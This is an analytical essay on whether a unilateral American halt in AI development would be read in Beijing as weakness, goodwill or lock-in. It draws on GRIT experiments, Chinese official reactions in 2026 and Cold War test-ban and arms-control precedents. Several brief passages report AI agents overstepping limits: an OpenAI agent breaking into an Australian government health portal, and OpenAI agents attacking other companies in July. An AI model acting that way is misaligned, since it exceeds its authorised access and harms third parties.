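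If Chinese leaders saw a US halt in AI development as goodwill, they would conclude that Washington feared the technology more than it feared China. They would probably not stop everything at once, since they might be wrong. But they could respond with a small step, such as a pause of their own or an invitation to inspectors, and then watch what Washington did.

If rival leaders saw an American halt as an attempt to lock in a lead, they would notice that American companies and armed forces still had the best models, and that Washington could now cite safety to argue that everyone else should stop. They would refuse to follow. Unlike leaders who saw the halt as weakness, they would also denounce it loudly to keep other governments from joining, and demand that the United States give up whatever kept it ahead.

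| What the rival sees | What it would do | What might change its mind |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness | Carry on quietly and raise its demands | A believable threat to restart |
| Goodwill | Answer with a small step of its own | Signs of secret work |
| Lock-in | Refuse, object in public and demand an end to the chip controls | The leader giving up part of its lead |

Washington would find it hard to convince rivals that its restraint was neither a sign of weakness nor an attempt to lock in its lead. Keeping research teams and data centres ready to restart would show that it had stopped by choice, but would also make rivals more likely to suspect a lock-in.

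Washington's other actions during a halt could therefore matter more than the halt itself. Suppose Beijing considers 100 possible American governments, of which 20 want a joint halt, 50 want to lock in their lead and 30 are too weak to carry on. If 10 of the first group, 20 of the second and 18 of the third would halt but keep the chip controls, then only 10 of those 48 governments want a joint halt. That is 21 per cent, barely above the original 20, so Beijing would learn almost nothing from seeing a halt with the controls still in place. If another 6 of the first group, 1 of the second and 3 of the third would halt and also lift the controls, seeing both steps would raise Beijing's estimate to 60 per cent. By lifting the controls, however, Washington would take the risk described earlier, that China would have more chips if the talks failed.

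### Why a hostile government is hard to reassure

The example assumes that Chinese leaders weigh new evidence fairly. But the political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968) that leaders tend to fit new information into their existing beliefs, so a government that regards another as hostile will find a hostile explanation for a friendly act. In 1962, Ole Holsti found that John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state for most of the 1950s, attributed friendlier Soviet behaviour to Soviet weakness, so it did not improve his opinion of the Soviet Union.

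Jervis didn't think this was always foolish, because a single event is often ambiguous and past experience is a reasonable guide to interpreting it. But he also expected leaders to find it hard to believe that others see them as a threat. Americans might therefore assume that Beijing could only welcome their restraint, and treat a refusal to join as proof of aggression. He also expected leaders to overestimate their own influence when a rival does what they want. If Chinese laboratories slowed down for lack of chips, supporters of an American halt would be tempted to credit the halt.

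Andrew Kydd, another American political scientist, studied which gestures can overcome this suspicion in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). He argues that a gesture must be a costly signal, but small enough for a trustworthy government to risk, since that government also has doubts about its rival. Suppose a sincere American government would give up three months of its lead to gain China's trust, and one that planned to race in secret would give up two. A pause that gave up two and a half months would be convincing. If the secret racer expected to gain enough that it would give up four months, no pause the sincere government was willing to risk would distinguish the two.

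Psychologists have found that people also value an offer less because an adversary made it, an effect called reactive devaluation. Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger's *Barriers to Conflict Resolution* (1991) describes a 1980s study in which the researchers asked American pedestrians about a plan for deep cuts in both superpowers' nuclear weapons. When they said the plan came from President Ronald Reagan, 90 per cent thought it favoured the United States or treated both sides evenly. The figure was 80 per cent when they attributed it to unnamed policy analysts and 44 per cent when they attributed it to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

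Some of that fall is sensible, since Gorbachev would hardly have proposed a plan that he thought bad for the Soviet Union. This reasoning is harder to apply to an experiment at Stanford University, where students wanted the university to sell its shares in companies that did business in South Africa. Researchers showed the students two partial measures, and they thought less of whichever one they believed the university was about to adopt. Since the university was the same in both cases, the students seem to have valued a concession less simply because it was on offer.

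If Chinese leaders react the same way, a proposal for a joint halt would have a better chance if it came from scientists or a neutral government than from Washington. A unilateral halt would avoid this problem at first, because it isn't an offer that Beijing has to accept. But the problem would return as soon as Washington asked China to match the halt, and the American halt would make any later request for a joint one look like an American plan.

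### Testing GRIT in the laboratory

Charles Osgood designed GRIT, a strategy of small, announced concessions, to overcome this kind of suspicion. Psychologists tested it in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do better if both cooperate than if both cheat, but each does better still by cheating while the other cooperates. The two bakers faced the same temptation to cheat over Sunday closing.

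Lindskold and Collins (1978), in *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals*, had 32 groups and 32 individuals play 30 rounds each. The participants thought they were facing another person, but the researchers had programmed the opponent to follow one of four strategies. Under GRIT, the opponent stated its general intentions, announced its choices and retaliated to some extent when the participant took advantage. Under the second strategy, it also made announcements but used them to deceive. Under the third, tit-for-tat, it copied the participant's last move without announcing anything. Under the fourth, it cooperated half of the time.

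Participants cooperated most with the GRIT opponent, whether they played as individuals or as groups. The group result matters for governments because earlier research had found groups less conciliatory, and at times less cooperative, than individuals. The experiment also counts in favour of announcing restraint, since a silent tit-for-tat player rewards cooperation and punishes cheating but leaves the other player to work out what it is doing. But GRIT differs from tit-for-tat in several ways, so the experiment doesn't show whether the announcements, the initiative or the milder retaliation produced the extra cooperation.

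GRIT's advantage disappeared towards the end of the last ten rounds, when all four opponents cooperated every time without announcing it. Steady cooperation may eventually have won over people whose opponents had deceived or ignored them, in which case a long halt might work without much diplomacy. Or people who had faced GRIT may have begun to exploit an opponent that no longer warned or punished them. The sample was also small, with only eight groups and eight individuals facing each strategy if Lindskold and Collins divided the participants evenly.

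In a later GRIT experiment, announcing "I will cooperate" drew more cooperation than announcing "If you cooperate, I will". The result favours halting first over conditional restraint, since a conditional promise implies that the speaker is also prepared to cheat. But players learned a round later whether a promise was true, and those who believed a false one lost a few points. A government that believed a false promise about superintelligence might have no later chance to respond.

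The GRIT opponent also retaliated, so its success is weak evidence about a halt that continues whatever the rival does. Gerald Shure, Robert Meeker and Earle Hansford tested a strategy closer to such a halt in *The Effectiveness of Pacifist Strategies in Bargaining Games* (1965). Participants faced an opponent who refused to use force against them, and most kept dominating him, even when they knew about his moral convictions.

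Harford and Solomon (1967) compared a "reformed sinner", who competed before turning to cooperation, with a "lapsed saint", who cooperated from the start and only later made cooperation conditional. The reformed sinner got more cooperation. A leading country that had been racing hard would resemble the reformed sinner, and Chinese leaders might value its halt more because they had seen it race.

In other experiments, one player learned what the other had done before choosing. Shafir and Tversky's *Thinking through Uncertainty* (1992) found that 16 per cent of players cooperated after learning that their partner had cooperated, and 3 per cent after learning that the partner had competed. When they didn't know, 37 per cent cooperated, so people were more likely to take advantage of a partner they knew had cooperated than to compete without knowing. Hayashi, Ostrom and colleagues (1999) found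 far more reciprocity among students in Japan and the United States, with 75 per cent of the Japanese and 61 per cent of the Americans cooperating once they knew that the other player had. Because the rate of cooperation with a cooperative partner ranged from 16 to 75 per cent, these experiments can't support a confident forecast of what a government would do.

Students in these games also face a simpler problem than governments. They play for small sums or for points, answer to nobody, and can keep playing after a mistake. Both players start equal, whereas an AI leader gives up a lead that its rival wants. Each sees the other's move immediately, while Chinese officials would have to find out what was happening inside American data centres. The payoffs are printed on a sheet, whereas governments may disagree about whether superintelligence would be dangerous. The players are usually strangers,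 without the hostile images that Jervis thought were very hard to change. The experiments do show that announced, limited cooperation backed by retaliation can work between people who are tempted to cheat, but they can't show how large a step would persuade a suspicious government.

### What Chinese officials and commentators said about slowing down

Chinese reactions to American restraint would be better evidence. But most of the reactions available in 2026 were to proposals, especially Amodei's essay of 12 September, which combined a slowdown with tighter chip controls.

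On 14 September, a reporter asked Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun about calls by Amodei, Musk and others to slow AI, and about Amodei's claim that Chinese AI threatened American security. According to Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity*, Guo called for open and inclusive development and warned against spreading threat narratives. The Associated Press, in Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026), translated the warning as "Fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition will only disrupt the process of global AI governance". Guo objected to how Amodei described China, but he did not say in either report whether anyone should slow down, though his answer is often summarised as a rejection of doing so.

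Ten days later, a Global Times article, reprinted in Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), dropped the distinction. It quoted nearly the same words from Guo and presented them as a response to the "slow down" narrative. The article dates the remarks only to "Monday", but the wording is close enough to suggest that they are those of 14 September.

The Global Times, a state tabloid that belongs to the Communist Party's main newspaper, was blunter. In an editorial on 13 September, it called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook". The editors wrote that the essay's true aim was "to attempt to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). They accused Amodei of wanting to choke Chinese AI to widen the gap and only then negotiate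 a slowdown. The Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026) lists the three measures they objected to: the ban on selling chips and chipmaking machines, the campaign against distillation, and stronger security against the theft of model weights.

This is the lock-in interpretation, and here a hostile image isn't needed to explain it. Amodei wrote that his measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", a passage that Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* quotes in full. McGuire would call that leverage, but a Chinese reader who believes Amodei's claim has good reason to see a lock-in.

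Other commentators drew conclusions that the text does not support. In the reprinted article, several Chinese experts treated the companies that wanted a slowdown and the officials who rejected one as parts of a single containment policy. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said of the companies, "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." This resembles the reasoning Jervis described, because no American position could count as evidence against it. Even an actual halt could be interpreted as containment.

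One of these experts, Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade, saw weakness instead. He described the slowdown talk as "a face-saving excuse" for companies whose enormous investments had not yet given them an overwhelming advantage. In support, the article cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which put the best American models only 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese ones. Readers who accept that figure may think the Americans want to stop because they are about to lose their lead.

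Several statements that sound like reactions to the slowdown were about something else. The Chinese Commerce Ministry accused Washington of pursuing "technological hegemony in AI" on 9 September, three days before Amodei's essay, in a statement on the American complaint about distillation. On the day the essay appeared, a senior Chinese security official published an article accusing "certain nations" of using their AI advantage to hinder others, according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). Given the timing, he can hardly have been replying to Amodei. In June, Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) attacked an Anthropic policy paper that asked Washington to slow China down, not itself.

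Many observers took a post by Yuyuantantian, an account linked to the broadcaster CCTV, as Beijing's terms for talks. It appeared on 30 August under the title "Anthropic Has Contracted the American Disease", according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). The writers complained that Washington wanted China to accept "an order partly defined by American companies". By that standard, a halt that Congress imposed on those companies would be more persuasive than a plan that one of them wrote, though the writers didn't consider such a halt.

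The state newspaper China Daily complained on 12 November that Washington's actions contradicted its words, because it advocated cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports to China. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, quoted in the Associated Press report, thought Beijing would ask what cooperation on safety could look like if China had no access to the most advanced computing power.

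### Institutes close to the Chinese government

Researchers at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a Beijing think tank with links to the Ministry of State Security, have been more open to limits. Li Yan, who heads its institute for technology and cybersecurity, wrote in *中美AI博弈｜從斷鏈走向智能向善 為何需建立安全紅線？*, an essay on the Hong Kong site HK01, that Washington increasingly understood that no country could deal with the risks alone. She called talks a major and positive signal whatever they covered, and suggested that the two governments notify each other of major AI incidents and rehearse extreme scenarios together.

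Li came closest to seeing goodwill, but she was welcoming American interest in talking. She also described the two countries as level in AI. If Chinese leaders believe this, an American halt wouldn't look like a leader's generosity, and they might feel less need to repay it. She named American zero-sum thinking as the main obstacle and would accept competition with three limits: neither side would cut the other's supply chains, both would restrict military uses, and a multilateral framework would cap the intensity of the competition.

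Liu Chong, who directs a CICIR centre for technology and strategy, published the most specific proposal days after the September summit. He wanted the two countries to agree on a common language for risk before attempting comprehensive rules. They would decide together which autonomous behaviour was dangerous, which model behaviour counted as a security incident, and when growing risk meant developers should slow or stop training. These details are second-hand, from Choi Heon-gyu's *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*, a report for the South Korean news agency Newspim based on an account in the South China Morning Post.

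That last question shows that a researcher close to China's security establishment was willing to discuss stopping. Liu did not demand an equal position in AI, and said that neither country would have to share its core technology or adopt the other's industrial policy. He wanted the arrangement to survive even if the competition became fiercer. But he preferred a system that adjusts as risks change over fixed red lines, and such a system would make it harder to tell when a country had to stop. He also expected American companies to disclose risks first, because most of their leading models are closed. Such unilateral openness requires a leader to give up less than a halt does, and Beijing could learn more from it.

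MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects Chinese statements of concern about AI. It cites both China's signature of the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI risk, an international statement, and a Chinese expert's warning of "existential risks" from models that deceive people. MIRI has drafted a treaty to halt superintelligence and was looking for good signs. The statements are evidence that Chinese experts and officials take the danger seriously, but they don't show that American restraint persuaded them.

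China's state media have also come to treat loss of control as a real danger. CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), broadcast in early October, compared the new incident channel to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis. It included a remark by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton that no country wants AI to take over. Its examples were an OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian government health portal and an American military AI system that mistook an ordinary merchant ship for one carrying nuclear material. Viewers could conclude that AI is dangerous and that the Americans should be the ones to stop.

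### Sullivan's "trap" and the Chinese reaction to limits

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times in May 2026 that Chinese officials naturally viewed any American diplomatic initiative that involved restricting a capability "as being a trap". He was explaining the 2024 talks in Geneva, where Chinese diplomats complained about export controls.

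Critics can use the remark to argue against halting first, and supporters can use it to argue against pressure, but it fits neither argument perfectly. Sullivan was describing proposals for limits that China would have to accept, at a time when the United States was restricting China's access to chips and offering no limit on its own laboratories. The United States had made no sacrifice, so he wasn't describing China's reaction to one. He also pointed out that the two governments agreed later in 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, which he called "a breaking of the seal". The suspicion evidently didn't prevent a narrow agreement whose terms were the same for both.

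He also attributed the failure in Geneva to Chinese officials being less convinced than Americans that AI would soon match people at every task, which made the extreme risks seem abstract to them. If that was the main obstacle, they could have believed an American halt was sincere and still seen no reason to join it. By May 2026, the debut of Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed both governments and revived interest in an emergency channel. The model's capabilities appear to have done more than any American gesture to bring Beijing back to the subject.

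### Reactions to actual restraint

American companies have held back in a few cases, but none tested how Beijing would respond to a national halt. Anthropic kept Mythos from general release because of the damage it could do to other people's computer systems. The company presumably saw this as caution, but according to Bloomberg, Chinese officials worried that someone would use the model against their country and asked why Anthropic denied China access for normal purposes. A restriction on who may use a system looks like a weapon to those it excludes, and the officials had reason to be suspicious, since Anthropic had blocked Chinese-controlled companies from its services the year before. A halt in training would not exclude some customers while serving others.

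The government imposed the June suspension of Anthropic's two models, but the suspension shut out foreigners on security grounds, and a Chinese competitor used it to advertise. OpenAI's pause was brief and followed an accident in July, when its agents attacked other companies. The pause apparently made little impression on Ma Jihua, who predicted two months later that no company would slow down. These cases suggest that a brief or selective restriction earns no trust in China, but they can't show what a general and lasting one would do.

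With the state's encouragement, Chinese companies have put less effort than American ones into building AI that matches people at everything, and more into applications for factories and services. The Los Angeles Times found that American specialists disagree about why. Sullivan thinks it reflects a real difference in beliefs. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, attributes it to weakness, because Chinese laboratories lack computing power. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said that others in Washington wonder whether it conceals a secret programme "hidden in the mountains somewhere".

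China never announced its strategy as restraint, so this case does not test how rivals interpret a halt. Still, the Americans disagreed about how to interpret the strategy despite years of contact, public research papers and published company accounts. According to the newspaper, they also have reason to distrust a Chinese claim to be behind, because Beijing used such a claim in talks on joining the World Trade Organization and on cybersecurity to obtain terms that Washington later regretted.

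## Unilateral steps before arms control treaties

No AI power has yet held back in a way that tested its rival's response. The nuclear powers have, and their archives show some of what each side thought of the other's restraint. In five well-known cases between 1958 and 1991, one government limited its weapons before any treaty required it. In two others, the United States and its allies pursued new weapons and then traded them away. In each case, it matters what the government gave up, what it kept, whether the rival matched it, whether and how soon a treaty followed, and whether anyone could check compliance.

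### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

Between 1953 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain exploded 231 nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, and the fallout frightened people around the world. At the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was halting its tests. It kept its weapons and laboratories, and the timing was favorable because it had just finished a series of tests and the Americans were about to begin one. Even so, the announcement put Washington under "great political pressure", according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified American documents.

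President Dwight Eisenhower already saw some advantage in a moratorium. In 1954 he had told his advisers that accepting one could put the Soviets "on the spot", because "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers." But the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission wanted to keep testing to preserve the American lead in warheads, and he was reluctant to overrule the commission. The Soviet halt made further delay embarrassing. Rather than match it immediately, Eisenhower agreed with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that scientists from both sides should study how to detect violations. The scientists concluded that 170 monitoring posts could catch 90 per cent of underground explosions of five kilotons or more.

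On 22 August 1958, the day after the Geneva Conference of Experts finished its report on detecting nuclear tests, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. All three countries rushed to test in September and October, and the Soviet Union ended its unilateral halt after about six months. The joint moratorium began around the end of October, when treaty talks opened in Geneva.

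The moratorium lasted almost three years without producing a treaty. The Americans wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, partly to rule out secret tests and partly to open up Soviet society to outsiders. The Soviets wanted a veto over inspections. The two sides had settled many of their differences by the spring of 1960, but on 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, ending hope of an agreement at that month's Paris summit.

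Khrushchev ended the moratorium during a crisis over Berlin. He announced the decision on 30 August 1961, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. President Kennedy ordered underground tests on 5 September, after three Soviet explosions, but waited until the following spring to test in the atmosphere. The two countries exploded more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

The Soviet Union had prepared for the end of the moratorium well in advance. An American official estimated, in a discussion printed in *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*, that it had been arranging the new tests since the spring of 1961 and had "vigorously" continued design work since 1958. Research had therefore continued while the moratorium stopped the explosions. Some American officials also suspected secret tests, but without agreed inspections they had no reliable way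 to check. A country that paused its large AI training runs could similarly keep its researchers working on better methods, and whichever side planned the end of the pause would restart first.

### Kennedy's pledge and the Limited Test Ban Treaty

In a speech at American University in Washington on 10 June 1963, Kennedy promised that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere "so long as other states do not do so". The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the speech records that he meant the pledge to show American good faith. The pledge was conditional, but it took effect at once, without waiting for a Soviet promise. The United States kept its arsenal and could still test underground. Kennedy called the pledge "no substitute for a formal binding treaty" (Council on Foreign Relations, *John F. Kennedy's Strategy of Peace Speech*).

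On 5 August, eight weeks after Kennedy's speech, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Khrushchev had told the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, that the speech was the "best statement made by any President since Roosevelt". The Soviet government broadcast a full translation of it.

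People who recommend GRIT often cite this case. One of them, Bidgood, notes that Kennedy's papers list a copy of Osgood's book sent by a man in Ann Arbor, but that doesn't show that Kennedy read it. The speech also may not deserve most of the credit for the treaty. It announced that high-level talks would soon begin in Moscow, so the two governments had already agreed to negotiate before Khrushchev heard the pledge. Khrushchev had also written to Kennedy in December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, that it was time "to put an end once and for all to nuclear tests" (quoted in American University's *JFK's AU Speech*, 2013).

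The United States had been proposing limited bans of this kind since 1959. According to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*, the Soviet Union in February 1960 refused one that would have started with atmospheric tests, and Khrushchev rejected the idea until the late spring of 1963. Burr and Montford suggest that his quarrel with China helped change his mind. Harriman thought Khrushchev wanted to isolate the Chinese, who were developing their own bomb, as "the only nation refusing to cooperate on this highly emotional subject". Kennedy's pledge probably improved the mood and sped up a deal that Khrushchev had his own reasons to want.

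The treaty also became possible because the two sides left out underground tests. This made inspections on Soviet soil unnecessary, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains. American negotiators had lowered their demand from about 20 inspections a year to between 8 and 10, and Kennedy was willing to consider 5 or 6, but Khrushchev would not accept more than 2 or 3. He later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". A country that is behind in AI could refuse inspections for the same reason, even if it meant to comply.

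Kennedy also had to make concessions to the American military chiefs, whose opposition could have defeated the treaty in the Senate. They accepted it on conditions about future testing and better monitoring. Both superpowers then routinely tested weapons underground, so the treaty did much more to reduce fallout than to slow weapons development. An AI agreement that covered only the release of new models would have the same weakness, since developers could keep building them.

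### Nixon and biological weapons

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks, whatever other countries did. He kept the nuclear arsenal, chemical weapons for retaliation and research on defences against biological weapons. His advisers considered biological weapons unreliable in battle and unnecessary for a country with nuclear weapons, so he gave up less than the announcement suggests.

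Nixon's announcement appeared to succeed diplomatically. Soviet negotiators had insisted on a single treaty for chemical and biological weapons, but they dropped this demand in 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972, less than two and a half years after the announcement. It banned biological weapons entirely but provided for no inspections.

The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its secret programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to be civilian. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from former employees, some of whom defected. Even Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know about top-level decisions, so their accounts are better evidence of what the programme did than of why Soviet leaders wanted it. One of them, Ken Alibek, recalled that he and his colleagues did not believe Nixon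 and assumed that the Americans were hiding their own programme.

The United States really did destroy its weapons, but if his colleagues were typical, the Soviet specialists best placed to judge the news thought it was a trick. The treaty did not change their minds, because neither country could inspect the other. Critics of moving first can fairly say that Nixon got the Soviet Union to sign a treaty but not to comply with it. His defenders can reply that he gave up weapons the United States did not need, so the Soviet violation did not make the country much less safe. That defense would not apply to superintelligence if a secret project might give a cheater a decisive advantage.

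### The halt that Washington did not match

The 1963 treaty left underground tests legal, and Mikhail Gorbachev unilaterally stopped Soviet ones on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. He first planned to resume testing at the end of 1985 unless the United States also stopped. The Christian Science Monitor's *Ins and outs of Gorbachev's nuclear test ban* lists the extensions that followed. After an American test on 10 April 1986, the Soviet news agency declared the moratorium over, but Gorbachev extended it again after the Chernobyl nuclear accident. In August 1986 he extended it to the end of the year.

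The Reagan administration dismissed the Soviet halt in testing as propaganda. In December 1985 Gorbachev wrote to President Ronald Reagan that American inspectors could come to the Soviet Union if both countries stopped testing. The offer got the administration's attention, according to Time, because Soviet governments had refused such access for 25 years. But the White House had objections besides verification, arguing that the Soviet Union had made rapid gains and that the United States had to test the weapons it relied on, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Won't Test A-Arms if U.S. Doesn't* (1986). In August 1986 a spokesman said a moratorium was "not in our security interests", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1* (1986).

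The halt had more effect on Reagan's critics. Both houses of Congress passed resolutions in favour of a test ban, partly because of Gorbachev. On 20 August 1986, American government analysts concluded that Gorbachev's latest extension seemed "designed primarily to play to West European and U.S. critics" of Reagan's policy (Reagan Library, 1986). They may have been right about the purpose, but a leader who sincerely wanted the United States to join would have appealed to the same people.

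Soviet leaders also considered who would be blamed for ending the moratorium. On 8 December 1986, a group of senior officials proposed announcing that Soviet tests would resume after the first American explosion of 1987, and informing several foreign leaders and the head of the United Nations beforehand (Zaykov, Sokolov and colleagues, 1986). In its public statement, the Soviet Union claimed that the halt had involved "serious sacrifices" for its security and repeated its offer of inspections, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986). The United States tested in early February, and the Soviet Union resumed testing later that month, after a halt of about 18 months that the United States had not matched.

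Governments did not complete a treaty banning all nuclear tests until 1996, and the US Senate has never approved it. The National Security Archive, a Washington research group that publishes declassified documents, described the treaty's chances in the Senate as remote.

The testing moratorium may still have affected other negotiations. In January 1986 Gorbachev proposed abolishing nuclear weapons. According to the National Security Archive, the proposal surprised the Reagan administration and divided it for more than a month. Inspections, which he had offered in the testing dispute, became part of a missile treaty two years later. No one can separate the moratorium's effect from that of his other proposals.

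### The initiatives of 1991

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons, which have short ranges and are meant for the battlefield, and remove others from its ships. He asked the Soviet Union to respond, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. Russian President Boris Yeltsin reaffirmed and extended them in January 1992. Both countries kept their long-range missiles, and the United States kept some nuclear bombs in Europe.

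This was the quickest and broadest exchange of unilateral steps in the nuclear era. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington advocacy group, cites the historian Raymond Garthoff's remark that the arms race ran in reverse, which is almost how Osgood had described GRIT. The group also thinks the exchange showed that governments can cut their arsenals without slow treaty negotiations.

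But Gorbachev already had reasons to reciprocate, and Bush's announcement let him do so quickly. He had survived an attempted coup in August, his country was breaking up, and both governments worried about thousands of small warheads in republics that might soon be independent.

No treaty on tactical weapons followed. Corin notes in *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* that the promises were not legally binding and that neither side could verify them. Such promises could be made quickly, which was an advantage in 1991, but they left each country with no way to prove later that it had kept them.

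### Safeguard and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

In early 1969 Nixon proposed Safeguard, a system for shooting down incoming nuclear missiles. The plan allowed for up to 12 sites, far more than the single Soviet system around Moscow, according to *Nixon and Arms Control*. The first strategic arms limitation talks, known as SALT, opened that November. Safeguard has become the standard example of a bargaining chip, although historians disagree about whether Nixon intended it as one. The National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* emphasises that he and his adviser Henry Kissinger wanted a working defence against accidental or small attacks and had not planned the treaty's strict limits.

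In 1970 the United States proposed letting each country defend only its capital. The National Security Archive notes that Kissinger apparently expected a refusal. But Soviet leaders had already decided that a race in missile defences was against their interests, and the proposal let them keep the Moscow system. Nixon and Kissinger then spent more than a year trying to get permission for more sites. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of May 1972 allowed each side two sites with 100 interceptors apiece.

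American officials knew they had traded away a missile defence system that Congress might not have funded. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of talking points defending the agreements, concedes that the full Safeguard system could not pass Congress "under any circumstances". Even a four-site version tended to win support only as a bargaining chip.

Supporters of bargaining chips can still point to what the United States got in return. Nixon and Kissinger had insisted on limiting offensive missiles as well as defences, and a separate agreement froze the number of Soviet missile launchers. According to the talking points, this "interrupts the momentum of Soviet programs" while leaving American plans for missiles with several warheads alone. After visiting the Safeguard site in North Dakota, a senior Pentagon official called the system a "catalyst" for the agreements, according to the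 U.S. Army's *SMDC History*. The Soviet Union wanted to avoid a race in defences, which explains both why Safeguard was useful in the talks and why the United States could not get more sites.

Each side could check compliance with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by satellite, and the Senate approved it by 88 votes to 2. But the United States closed its only Safeguard site in February 1976, and by about 1980 some American defence analysts believed that their country had lost most of a five-to-ten-year technological lead in missile defence. They blamed the talks for undermining American funding while the Soviet Union kept up its research. A treaty with equal limits can therefore erode one side's lead if the other side does more of the permitted work.

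### NATO's missiles and the INF Treaty

In December 1979 NATO decided to station 572 new American missiles in Western Europe in response to Soviet SS-20 missiles aimed at the region. In the same decision, without giving up anything in advance, it offered talks to limit such weapons on both sides and planned to deploy the missiles if the talks failed. Kieninger writes that the policy rested on the belief that lasting arms control "had to begin with an arms buildup".

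At first the decision made relations worse. According to the National Security Archive's *Thirtieth Anniversary of NATO's Dual-Track Decision*, some officials in Moscow felt they now had nothing to lose by invading Afghanistan, and Soviet troops invaded that month. Huge crowds protested in Western Europe. The Soviet Union would not give up the SS-20s, NATO began deploying its own missiles in 1983, and Soviet negotiators walked out. Talks resumed in 1985, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. In December 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated all US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors from each country monitored the other's compliance.

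NATO's governments had not clearly decided whether they wanted the missiles or wanted to trade them away. According to *The zero option and NATO's dual-track decision*, they had formally decided that the missiles were necessary, yet lacked the will to rule out giving up all of them in negotiations. A bargaining chip is more convincing if its owner wants to keep it, but that owner may also be reluctant to trade it.

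Historians and participants disagree about why Moscow gave in. Wittner, in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, quotes George H. W. Bush's 1992 claim, "We said 'peace through strength,' and it worked", and notes that the historian John Lewis Gaddis took a similar view. Hans-Dietrich Genscher, then West Germany's foreign minister, told DW that the decision had led to the missiles being scrapped, as its supporters had promised. DW adds that the cost of the arms race drove Gorbachev's reforms and made him open to talks. But Gorbachev and two of his senior colleagues, Anatoly Chernyaev and Anatoly Dobrynin, denied that American military power had intimidated them. Wittner gives much of the credit to the antinuclear movement, and other historians stress the trust that grew between Reagan and Gorbachev.

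None of these explanations fits the dates alone. The Soviet Union left the talks in 1983, when Western pressure was at its height. The treaty came after Gorbachev took power, and only after he made an important concession by no longer demanding limits on Reagan's planned space-based missile defence as part of the same deal. The change of leader therefore helps explain the treaty's date. NATO's deployment helps explain its terms, because NATO had no comparable missiles in Europe before 1983 and would otherwise have had much less to trade for the SS-20s.

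### What the record can support

| Case | Given up | Kept | Did the rival match it? | Treaty | Could anyone check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet test halt, 1958 | All tests, for about six months | Weapons and design work | Yes, by a joint moratorium that lasted until 1961 | None on all tests, a partial ban after five years | Only in part |
| Kennedy's pledge, 1963 | Tests in the atmosphere | Underground tests and the arsenal | Yes | After eight weeks | Yes, from a distance |
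| Nixon's renunciation, 1969 | Biological weapons | Nuclear and chemical weapons | On paper only | After less than two and a half years | No |
| Gorbachev's test halt, 1985 | Underground tests, for about 18 months | The arsenal | No | None on all tests until 1996 | He offered inspections |
| Bush's initiative, 1991 | Most tactical nuclear weapons | Long-range weapons and some bombs | Yes, within days | None | No |
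| Safeguard, 1969 | Most of a planned missile defence, as part of the treaty | Offensive weapons with several warheads | Yes, both accepted limits | After about three years | Yes, by satellite |
| NATO's missiles, 1979 | All the new missiles, as part of the treaty | Other nuclear forces | Yes, both destroyed theirs | After eight years | Yes, by inspectors |

Rivals responded to four of the five first moves, but only Kennedy's pledge soon led to a treaty that both sides broadly kept. The pledge covered only nuclear tests that each country could detect from outside the other's borders, and it applied only while other countries also refrained. Both attempts to use weapons as bargaining chips ended in verifiable treaties, although NATO waited eight years for its own, through one of the tensest periods of the Cold War.

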